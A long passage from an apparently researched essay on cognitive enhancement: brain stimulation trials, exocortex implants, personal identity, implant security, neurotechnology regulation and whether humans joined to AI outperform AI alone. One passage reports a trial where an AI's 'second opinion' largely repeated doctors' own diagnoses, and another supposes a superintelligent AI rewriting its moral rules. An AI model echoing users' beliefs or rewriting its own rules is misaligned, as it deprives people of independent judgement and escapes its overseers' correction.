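In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 47 patients, including 14 from the earlier study. For 13 patients, the researchers had accidentally trained the program on scrambled data, so the stimulation came at effectively random times. These patients served as a useful control group and didn't improve, while the 34 with correctly timed stimulation did. The researchers hadn't assigned patients to the groups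 at random, so other differences might have contributed. The benefit was greatest when the stimulation was near white matter with strong connections to the rest of the memory network.

*Traumatic Brain Injury and Neuromodulation Techniques in Rehabilitation* describes a similar trial in patients with brain injuries, who remembered 19 per cent more from the lists with stimulation. Like the hippocampal work, this line of research comes mainly from one group of collaborators.

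Stimulation can also make memory worse. Jacobs and colleagues found this in a study of 49 patients, *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016). In *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?* (2024), Mohan and Jacobs discuss possible reasons and argue for customised stimulation. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory* examines whether the connections running through each stimulation site explain the differences.

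Timing matters because stimulating during periods of good function was likely to make memory worse, the principal investigator of the programme behind Ezzyat's 2018 study says in an article by the journalist Jake Remaly. This suggests a limit on the method. If it works by correcting lapses, even a perfect version would only let people remember as well as they already do at their best moments. Healthy people with fewer lapses would have less to gain.

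Some improvements are narrower still. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects but not scenes*, Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that stimulating the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, helped people recognise pictures of objects but not scenes.

### Stimulation from outside the head

Almost everyone in the implant trials had epilepsy, and many had impaired memory. Stimulation from outside the head is easier to test in healthy people. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil on the scalp produces a magnetic field that activates the cortex beneath it. Riddle (2026) explains in *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation* that repeated sessions over days to weeks can produce lasting changes. The field can't reach the hippocampus directly, so researchers target connected areas on the brain's surface.

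Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026) combined studies of healthy people and patients in *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory*. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) at parieto-occipital sites, towards the back of the head, reliably improved episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. The effect was selective for episodic memory compared with non-memory abilities. This is good news for treating memory loss, but it also means the best-supported non-invasive method has not raised general thinking ability.

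Other targets have given mixed results. *From Correlation to Causation* lists several small TMS studies of healthy young adults. In one with 30 participants, stimulating the precuneus reduced errors about where a memory came from, but stimulating the nearby left parietal cortex had no effect. In another, with 22 participants, stimulation reduced free recall of events from their own lives. In a third, with 16 participants, stimulating the right frontal cortex helped people who gave a task their full attention but impaired those who divided it.

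Weak currents applied through the scalp offer a way to coordinate distant brain areas, as a working-memory device might. *Mapping memory at scale* describes a 2012 study that applied alternating currents over the frontal and parietal cortex. Performance improved when the two currents rose and fell together and worsened when one rose as the other fell. *Neuroprosthetics* describes a test of the same principle with electrodes inside the head.

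Steady currents have a poorer record. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) combined studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition, although critics disputed how they had grouped the studies. This evidence gives little reason to expect stimulation alone to make healthy people much more intelligent, though it doesn't rule out a better device.

### The exocortex on a screen

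Any implant also has to compete with AI models that people can use through a screen. Yager (2024), in *Towards a Science Exocortex*, proposes a set of AI agents that work for one researcher. Each agent is a language model with access to tools and documents. Different agents would run experiments, analyse data, search the literature and develop ideas. They would pass work to one another and bring only the most important decisions and results to the researcher.

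Yager, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, hopes the system will feel like an expansion of the researcher's own mind. He uses existing interfaces for now and may add brain implants later. Like the AI earbud, his system is a tool and not an exocortex by Sotala and Valpola's definition.

It is still a strong alternative. It needs no surgery, its user can stop at any time, and developers can replace individual agents with better ones. It can also work for hours without occupying the researcher's attention. Bostrom objects that the eyes already bring in more information than the mind can use, which weakens the case for a faster connection to the same agents.

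Yager's agents might even help Sotala and Valpola's economist, who doesn't know that a fact from physics is relevant. An agent that read the economist's drafts could point out the fact without being asked. An implant would have a clear advantage only if it could act on a thought the economist had not yet put into words, or if it made the fact part of the economist's reasoning more readily than a message on a screen would.

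### A fair test

To find out whether an implant adds anything, researchers should have the same people solve equivalent sets of problems alone, with an AI model on a screen, and with the same model through the implant. The model should have the same setup in both AI conditions, including its instructions, the documents it can consult and the time it has. Researchers can then compare working alone with using the screen to see how much the AI helps, and the screen with the implant to see whether the operation was worthwhile. They should give participants as much practice with the screen as with the implant and randomize the order of the conditions. They could also test the AI alone, as studies of human–AI teams do, to see whether the person contributes anything.

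The test also needs sham stimulation, in which the implant delivers signals that have the same strength and frequency but belong to a different problem. Neither the participants nor the people scoring the results should know which sessions are real, and participants should guess afterwards, in case the sensations reveal which is which. The test also needs sessions with no stimulation, because a sham can do harm. In Roeder and colleagues' patients with serious head injuries, the helpful pattern beat the control pattern by 20 percentage points but beat no stimulation by only 10, so leaving out the sessions without stimulation would have doubled the apparent benefit.

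Researchers should also test every participant before surgery. Otherwise, an implant that damaged someone's thinking when it was put in, then partly made up for the damage when it was switched on, would look like an improvement.

The test problems should be new to the participants and absent from the AI's training data. After solving one with the device, each participant should explain the solution and apply the same idea to a different problem without help. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing what people can do alone separately from what they can do with AI. It warns of "fluent incompetence", in which a student produces good work with AI without becoming able to do it unaided. Someone with an implant could have the same problem, and it might be harder to notice if the AI's suggestions felt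 like their own ideas.

Researchers should test people with the device switched off immediately, after a week and after several months. If people still do better than before surgery, and better than a comparison group that had the same practice, their brains have probably learned something lasting. If they return to their old level, the gain depends on the device. The memory trials don't settle this, because the pictures patients remembered after stimulation had stopped were ones they had studied during it. Nobody showed that patients had become better at remembering new pictures without stimulation.

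A large gain wouldn't require a large trial. For a simple comparison of scores before and after, the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain is roughly

n = 7.8 × (s / d)²

where d is the average gain and s is the SD of the changes in people's scores. For a good IQ test, s is about 6.7 points from measurement error alone. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 39 people, and 5 points about 14. A handful of people would be enough for a gain of 15 points, provided most of them responded similarly. If an implant came anywhere near Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SDs, researchers would hardly need statistics to notice.

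### One memory task or general cognitive ability?

Suppose an implant improves people's recall of word lists by 0.5 SD. People with higher general cognitive ability tend to remember more words, so a rise in general ability could explain the result. The implant might also have helped only with word lists. Other tests can distinguish these explanations, because

change in score = λ × change in general ability + change specific to that test

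where λ is the strength of the test's link with general ability, and all changes are in SDs. If λ is 0.5 for word lists and the whole improvement came from general ability, then general ability must have risen by 1 SD. The other scores should have risen too. The values of λ and the results below are invented, but λ is in a realistic range.

| Test | λ | Expected change if general ability rose by 1 SD | Result |
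|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling word lists | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Retelling a story | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Visual reasoning puzzles | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Learning the rules of an invented language | 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Mental arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

These results suggest that verbal memory improved. Story retelling improved a little, while scores on the tests most closely linked with general ability barely changed. If the researchers added the five scores together and converted the total to an IQ scale, the total would rise by about 3 points, compared with about 13 for a true rise of 1 SD in general ability. Reporting only the total could make a memory aid look like a small increase in intelligence, so researchers should publish the result of every test.

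The same pattern appears when people train their memories without a device. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training and found that people improved on tasks like the ones they had practised. They found no convincing evidence of better reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

In one case, practice produced a large but narrow gain in memory. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon describe a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He learned to group the digits into running times and other familiar numbers, and the longest string he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

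## Whether the gain belongs to the person and leaves their values intact

A person with an implant could pass every test of general ability, and the gain might still not be theirs. The device might be doing the thinking, or it might have changed who the person is or what they want.

### Otto's notebook and three implants

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, and automatically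 trusts what he finds in it. They leave open whether he must also have consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

Critics reply that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, think a brain implant is a better example of a tool that is part of thinking than a notebook is, because its signals don't have to come in through the senses. It could even run in the cloud if it were as well integrated as the brain's own parts. This integration requirement is almost exactly Sotala and Valpola's condition for an exocortex.

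Three imaginary implants meet the conditions to different degrees. All of them are constantly available only while they have power and a working connection.

| What the implant does | Easy access | Automatic trust | Accepted in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts | Yes, if a fact comes to mind like a memory | Usually, as with memory | Only for facts the person once learned |
| Proposes conclusions | Yes, if they arrive unprompted | Only if the person stops checking | No, because they are new |
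| Makes choices | The person doesn't have to do anything | Built in, if the person acts before checking | Only if the person set the rules beforehand |

An implant that stores facts is the device most like a notebook. Its owner can fairly say "I remember" if it holds only what they once learned. But if the manufacturer fills it with an encyclopaedia, the owner acquires beliefs that somebody else chose, on subjects the owner has never thought about.

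A person who checks every conclusion the second implant proposes is treating it as an adviser, so it stays outside their mind under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, which include automatic trust. Accepting every conclusion would meet that condition, but it would also let whoever controls the implant control what the person believes. Automatic trust makes sense for a record of what a person already knows, but much less sense for new claims. A better sign that a conclusion belongs to the person is whether they can explain and use it with the implant switched off.

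The conditions Clark and Chalmers set for beliefs don't transfer well to choices. An implant that ordered a meal or moved a hand before its owner had considered the matter could be constantly available, effortless and fully trusted, yet few people would call the result the owner's decision. To be the owner's, a choice would have to follow from what they value, and they would need a real chance to stop it. T15 has that chance because he can correct the sentences his speech implant produces. An exocortex that acted at the speed of thought might leave no time to intervene.

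Whether a device is part of the person's mind also affects whether relying on it is a loss. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, consider a patient with Alzheimer's who depends on an external memory. She has become less independent if the device is only a tool, but not if it is part of her own mind, because then she is relying on herself. They are warier of devices that organise memories into a story, as software already does with pictures from cameras worn around the neck. If an implant selected which events of someone's life came back to them, and in what order, it would shape their account of their own life more than they did.

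### Could replacing enough of the brain end the person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that people who radically enhance themselves may end their own lives without knowing it. Her argument is that a person must keep certain essential properties to go on existing, and philosophers disagree about which properties those are. Someone who replaces much of their brain therefore can't be sure of having kept them, and if they haven't, they no longer exist to benefit from the superior intelligence.

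Some philosophers think a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and personality continue. On this view, a chip could replace brain tissue if it preserved all of these. Others think a person is their living brain and body, so moving their thought to silicon would end them. A third group denies that there is a lasting self, so on their view no one's survival is at stake.

Schneider's main objection to the first view comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan, he is still lying in the machine. The android has the same memories and personality, but the two can't be one person, so a matching psychological pattern isn't enough for survival. Schneider suggests also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Unlike a scan, an exocortex that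 grew together with a living brain could meet this requirement.

Someone could also replace the brain slowly. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man called Dave who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month by silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. The argument then has two premises:

1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
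2. If that is true of every replacement, the Dave of month 100, whose brain is all silicon, is the original Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that losing 1 per cent of the brain can end a person. If the steps were smaller, they would have to say the same of losing a single neuron, although everyone loses neurons all the time. Chalmers uses the same steps to argue that Dave would stay conscious, because he finds both alternatives very hard to believe. Dave's consciousness could vanish suddenly, which would mean that a change to one tiny component had ended it, or it could fade, in which case Dave would keep insisting that nothing had changed while he lost most of his experience.

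Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 90 per cent. Surviving the first step therefore doesn't guarantee surviving the rest. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the work of the missing tissue, but this helps only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Chalmers himself mentions that survival may come in degrees. If a person kept 99 per cent of whatever matters each month and the losses compounded, only 37 per cent would remain after 100 months.

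Experiments might settle less of this than Schneider hopes. She proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace a part of the brain involved in consciousness and researchers ask whether the patient's experience has changed. The test could reveal a faulty chip, but if the chip copied the old tissue perfectly, the patient would give the same answers whether or not their experience had survived. Turner and Schneider accept that no comparable test exists for identity, because a copy would also insist that it was the original. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as survival. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 per cent leaned towards saying that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and rebuilds it from new matter, while 31 per cent leaned towards calling this death.

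An exocortex would mostly add to the brain, so the first versions should raise few of these worries. The risk grows as the added part takes over more of the thinking. Chalmers thinks people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines. If he is right, a person could meet the highest standard for superior intelligence only through the kind of change they are least sure of surviving. Weir concludes that people who care about survival have reason to prefer moderate enhancements, whichever view of identity they hold.

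Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancements over chips that replace brain tissue. This favours living grafts, but only for someone who thinks it matters what the brain is made of. Hébert's replacement tissue would be biological, but the person could lose memories, so anyone who thinks survival depends on memory and personality has more reason to fear it than a perfect chip.

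### When two minds become one

Sotala and Valpola give the example of Albert and Bob, who connect their brains until they become a single mind, "Albob". Albob remembers doing what each of them did and may feel like both. On some psychological theories he is both, but on others a person can survive only as someone who continues them and nobody else. Albob would then be a new person, and Albert and Bob would no longer exist. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone into such a merger would be murder, and whether Albob would have to honour the contracts that Albert signed.

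In *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm debate whether anyone should want to merge minds. One argument in favour is that it could help people cooperate. People who work towards a shared goal are tempted to leave the effort to others and can't be certain of one another's motives. Sotala and Valpola think a merger could remove both problems. It might also bring a closeness that lovers or old friends want for its own sake.

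One drawback of merging two minds is that each partner would expose their own secrets and those other people had trusted them with. Sotala and Valpola add that people can be wrong about how much they agree. Two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or the merger might produce preferences that neither had before. The partners would also lose the ability to disagree with each other. When two people reach the same conclusion separately, each has some check on the other's mistakes, which a single mind lacks.

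Consent is also difficult, because Albert can agree to a merger but may no longer exist afterwards to change his mind. A link that either partner could switch off would be much easier to justify, at least until memories and skills had spread across both brains.

### What people with implants report

Patients already describe changes in their sense of self. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) reports interviews with 29 people before and after they received deep brain stimulation. Their movement improved greatly, but 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. The study had no comparison group, and part of the strangeness may have come from suddenly being well after years of illness. *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste et al., 2017) describes a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years. He told a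 focus group that he could no longer tell whether his reactions came from the device, the depression or himself.

A Dutch case from 2004 shows how far brain stimulation can alter a person's judgement. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease became manic when his stimulator was on, and ran into serious financial and legal trouble. Adjusting the device didn't solve the problem. With it off, he could think clearly but was too disabled to leave bed. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They evidently trusted his judgement more with the stimulator off. If an exocortex made its owner more intelligent and also changed what they wanted, it would be far less clear which version of them should decide.

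A device can change someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that she and the device had become one, and the warnings gave her the confidence to live normally. The manufacturer, NeuroVista, then ran out of money, and she had to have the implant removed. She and her husband had tried to buy it, offering to remortgage their house. Years later she still grieved for it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer*, argue that forced removal of this kind may breach human rights. But another participant in the trial felt that the warnings took away their control, and became depressed.

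Leggett's distress is easy to explain without supposing that the implant was part of her mind, since she also lost her protection against seizures. But a company that removed an exocortex might take away memories and abilities as well as a useful service. Removing a living graft could also damage the cortex, as it did in Brown and colleagues' mice.

Leaving a device in place without support can be nearly as bad. Second Sight, the American company behind the Orion visual implant, stopped making its retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people worldwide had its devices. IEEE Spectrum's *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) describes a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, whose external processor broke. The company couldn't help, and he had to find a replacement through his own contacts. An exocortex would need spare parts, software and specialist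 doctors for decades, so its makers should set aside money for this before the first operation and publish the designs if they close.

### Are human values a safer starting point?

One argument for augmentation is that it starts with someone who already has human values. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists this as one way to give a powerful mind acceptable motives, by starting with a system whose motives are good enough and making it more intelligent. Schneider and Mandik explain that giving an AI moral rules is difficult because the rules are hard to state without loopholes, ethicists don't agree on the right ones, and a superintelligent AI might rewrite them. A person already understands what others mean by kindness or a promise, and friends and colleagues may have decades of evidence about how that person behaves.

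This is an advantage, but human values have never guaranteed good behaviour. People with ordinary human brains have run death camps. Even a decent person has lived among others who could usually resist them, vote them out or imprison them, so their record is weak evidence of how they would act if nobody could.

An operation could also change the values themselves. Hodak has suggested grafting neurons that release dopamine, and drugs that imitate dopamine may affect what people want. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) surveyed 3,090 patients for problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping and eating. About 17 per cent of those taking such drugs had at least one, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The study can't prove the drugs were responsible in every case, but it shows how closely a person's wants can be tied to one chemical system.

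A person's values might drift even if the operation didn't alter their motivation. Someone who understands more may see good reasons to give up old commitments, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from corruption. Schneider and Mandik imagine a future in which enhanced people announce solutions to the great problems of philosophy, and the unenhanced hear only gibberish. The unenhanced have no neutral way to find out whether the solutions are beyond them or the enhancement has gone wrong. People who try to supervise a superintelligent AI face the same problem.

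Competition could change a population's values even if no individual's values changed. Mandik argues that beings willing to bet on surviving a transfer to silicon might leave more copies of themselves than cautious ones. Sotala and Valpola similarly expect that minds that care little about their own identity could come to dominate if merging with other minds brings an economic advantage. Even if the first augmented people had typical human values, their successors might not.

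Enhancement could also give some people more power over others. Turner and Schneider warn that only the rich might be able to afford it, or that schools and employers might require it. A small group with much greater intelligence could use that advantage to get the next improvement first. The more the first augmented person outperforms everyone else, the more it matters who that person is and who paid for the operation.

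AI also has an advantage over augmented people, because engineers can copy a model, test the copies in thousands of situations and go back to an earlier version. Nobody can do that to a person, and attempting anything similar would be wrong. If the added part is itself an AI model, augmentation also faces the problem of giving AI good values. The claim that augmented people would have safer values than AI is therefore most convincing for modest gains in which the living brain still does most of the thinking. It is much weaker for the large gains needed to match a superior AI.

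### Who else can change the device?

An outsider who alters an exocortex might alter its owner's beliefs or wishes. Researchers have already broken into simpler implants. Halperin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, used radio equipment to read private data from a heart device, change its settings and, in the laboratory, make it deliver a shock. *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (Marin et al., 2018) describes similar weaknesses in a commercial brain stimulator, though the attacker had to be close to the patient.

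Stealing information from someone's brain may be easier than controlling them. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic et al., 2012), volunteers wore cheap scalp headsets while looking at pictures of banks, faces and numbers. Their brain responses reduced uncertainty about private facts, such as which bank they used, by roughly 15 to 40 per cent. An implant records far more than a headset, and an exocortex would need access to thoughts its owner had not chosen to express.

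Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to submit plans for finding and fixing security flaws. But the fixes arrive as software updates, so the manufacturer needs a way to change the device. If an implant proposes conclusions to its owner, an update could make it favour a product or a political party, and the owner might experience the change as a new opinion. Owners would be safer if they could refuse updates, return to an earlier version and turn off incoming signals with a physical switch that software could not override. An independent laboratory could also test whether each update changed the implant's suggestions.

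### Does the added tissue have interests of its own?

Living tissue raises the question of whether the added tissue could itself be conscious, much more than silicon does, because it is made of the same kind of cells that make people conscious. In a 2021 report on human neural organoids, the US National Academies found no sign that organoids at the time were conscious or could feel pain, but advised revisiting the question as they become more complex.

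A graft that works as part of its owner's brain probably has no moral claim separate from its owner's. Damage to the graft matters because it harms the owner, as damage to any other part of the cortex would. A large graft that survived but never integrated would be a harder case, because it could be active without contributing to the owner's experience and would have no way to report any experiences it might have of its own.

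One advantage of keeping the tissue outside the body is that doctors could disconnect and replace it, but that would be a serious matter if the tissue could suffer. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests taking this possibility seriously if an organoid has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The cortical cultures in use today have nothing like this, but engineers who wanted a more capable exocortex might have reason to add other brain regions, which would bring it closer to Birch's threshold. The donors of the original cells should also have a say, since someone who gave skin for medical research may not have expected it to be used to help a stranger think.

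### Rules on neural data and enhancement

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its supreme court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-recording headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator.

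Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado's rules took effect in 2024, California's and Montana's in 2025, and Connecticut's in July 2026. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before using such data, while California lets people limit its use afterwards. But Colorado's law covers biological data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it may exclude much of what an exocortex would record.

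Fewer rules deal with signals going into the brain. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use techniques beyond a person's awareness to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one possible means. An exocortex would routinely influence its owner without the owner noticing, so regulators would have to decide when its help counts as distortion.

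The European Union puts non-medical brain stimulators that work through the skull in its highest-risk class of device. Chinese ethics guidelines from 2024 allow some research on enhancement, under strict supervision. In the United States, the legal definition of a medical device includes products intended to affect the body's structure or function, so an implant for healthy people would need the regulator's approval. Turner and Schneider want that regulator to require sellers to tell buyers about the dispute over personal identity, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They suggest counselling before buyers decide, as many American hospitals require for genetic testing.

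## Whether a person joined to an AI outperforms the AI alone

The highest standard for superior intelligence requires an augmented person to match a superior AI. A person connected to such an AI meets that standard only if they contribute something to the result, so that the two together do better than the AI would alone.

### Musk's argument

Elon Musk worries that people will end up like the other primates. He points out in Axios' *Elon Musk* that when humans became much smarter than their relatives, they pushed them into small habitats, cages and zoos. He hopes to avoid this through a "symbiosis" with AI, and he explained how in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). His argument has three parts:

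1. People fall behind AI because their connection to computers is slow.
2. An implant with enough electrodes can remove the delay.
3. A person with a fast connection can keep pace with the AI.

Musk estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day, while an AI could communicate at trillions. He says that dealing with people would be like "talking to a tree" for the AI. He repeated the comparison in September 2026, putting the human peak at about 100 bits per second, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report. He added that anything that speeds up human communication would also improve alignment between people and machines. His peak is ten times Zheng and Meister's estimate, but both figures are far below the rate he gives for AI.

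However, a high data rate doesn't imply ability, since a video camera sends millions of bits per second and understands nothing. Musk also says an AI would get bored waiting for people to finish their sentences, but software can work on something else while it waits for one person.

In 2024 he expected the implants to reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the coming years, and perhaps a million within five years. Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits per second. He also expects sudden leaps in ability as the number of electrodes grows, but he doesn't explain what would cause them.

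Even a very fast implant might not let a person keep pace with the AI. Musk himself says that having to fit an idea into a few words can force the speaker to work out what matters most, and he thinks faster connections would probably make people more verbose. The person would also have to understand the AI's replies, which is Bostrom's objection to faster inputs.

### How a slow step limits a fast machine

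In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to take most of the time. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where p is the share of the original time that a machine can speed up, k is how many times faster the machine does that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose 5 per cent of the work must pass through a person's brain, so that p is 0.95.

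| Speed of the machine (k) | Speed-up with the person | Speed-up if the AI can do the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1,000 |
| No limit | Always below 20 | No limit |

If a person still has to do five hours of a job that used to take 100, the job would take at least five hours however fast the machine is.

A better interface would shorten only the time the person spends communicating. If four of the five hours were spent typing and reading, an instant connection would raise the limit from 20 to 100. If four were spent thinking, it would raise the limit only to 25. Someone who thinks for ten minutes and then speaks a 20-word instruction spends about 7.5 seconds talking, so an instant connection would save about 1 per cent of their time. Musk's argument works best for jobs in which people already know what they want to say and have a lot to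 say.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people with faster machines often take on bigger jobs. If five hours of human guidance were enough for 10,000 hours of work, the person's share would fall to 0.05 per cent and the limit on the speed-up would rise to 2,000 times. This gain would come from delegating more to the machine, which the person could do through a keyboard.

The law also does not account for quality, so a person who slows the work down may still be worth including if they improve the result.

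### Experiments with people and AI

Nobody has compared a person with an AI implant against the same AI working alone. The closest evidence comes from people who used AI on a screen.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Both figures are Hedges' g, which includes a correction for small samples.

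When people working alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but adding a person lowered the score by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows this clearly, because the researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
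| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The hotel review results count against Musk's argument. The AI's advice was that a review was real or fake, which is one bit of information and takes almost no time to read. People would have scored 73 per cent by accepting it every time, so slow communication can't explain why they did worse. A faster connection could also have carried the AI's reasons, but explanations made no significant difference on average in the 2024 review.

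Results were better when the task was to create something, such as text or an image, than when it was to choose from a list. Creative tasks showed an average gain of 0.19 over the better partner, while decisions showed a loss of 0.27. Few studies had looked at creative work, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that in creative work the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts.

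### Have newer models changed the result?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis of generative AI, again found a loss. It combined 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. Earlier evidence had given some reason to think the losses were disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

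The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Removing the most unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the earlier review also found a loss.

People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. Other features of those experiments might explain the difference, but a person plausibly adds more by doing what the AI does badly than by second-guessing everything it does.

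Medical trials also show how much the design of the collaboration matters. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a customised version of GPT-4 on the same cases with 70 doctors. The doctor and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

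Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors using it. The new design raised the doctors almost to the AI's level, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI's performance.

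The AI's second opinions were also less independent than they seemed. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. An exocortex that constantly read its owner's thoughts could likewise repeat the owner's beliefs instead of giving an independent answer.

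Members of the public did much worse. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios, some with an AI model and others with any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the comparison group. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, but the result suggests that people using a capable AI can fail to benefit from much of its ability.

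This is the best evidence for Musk's view that the connection is the weak point. An implant could help if it picked up a symptom the person hadn't thought to mention, but not if it only sent the same incomplete description faster.

### Could practice make the difference?

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most studies didn't tell participants whether their answers had been right. Those that did had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Someone with an exocortex could learn from its mistakes for years, so short experiments may underestimate the benefits of a long partnership.

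The 2024 review also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, because it needed a score for each working separately. It would have excluded, for example, an experiment that a biologist and an AI could design only together. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) adds that tests of medical reasoning don't cover the breadth of a doctor's work.

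People may be able to contribute more in research than in diagnosis, but even in research they help only if they know or notice things the AI doesn't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions.

### What happened in chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with computers. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. The computers apparently cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage, which had come partly from calculating better than Topalov.

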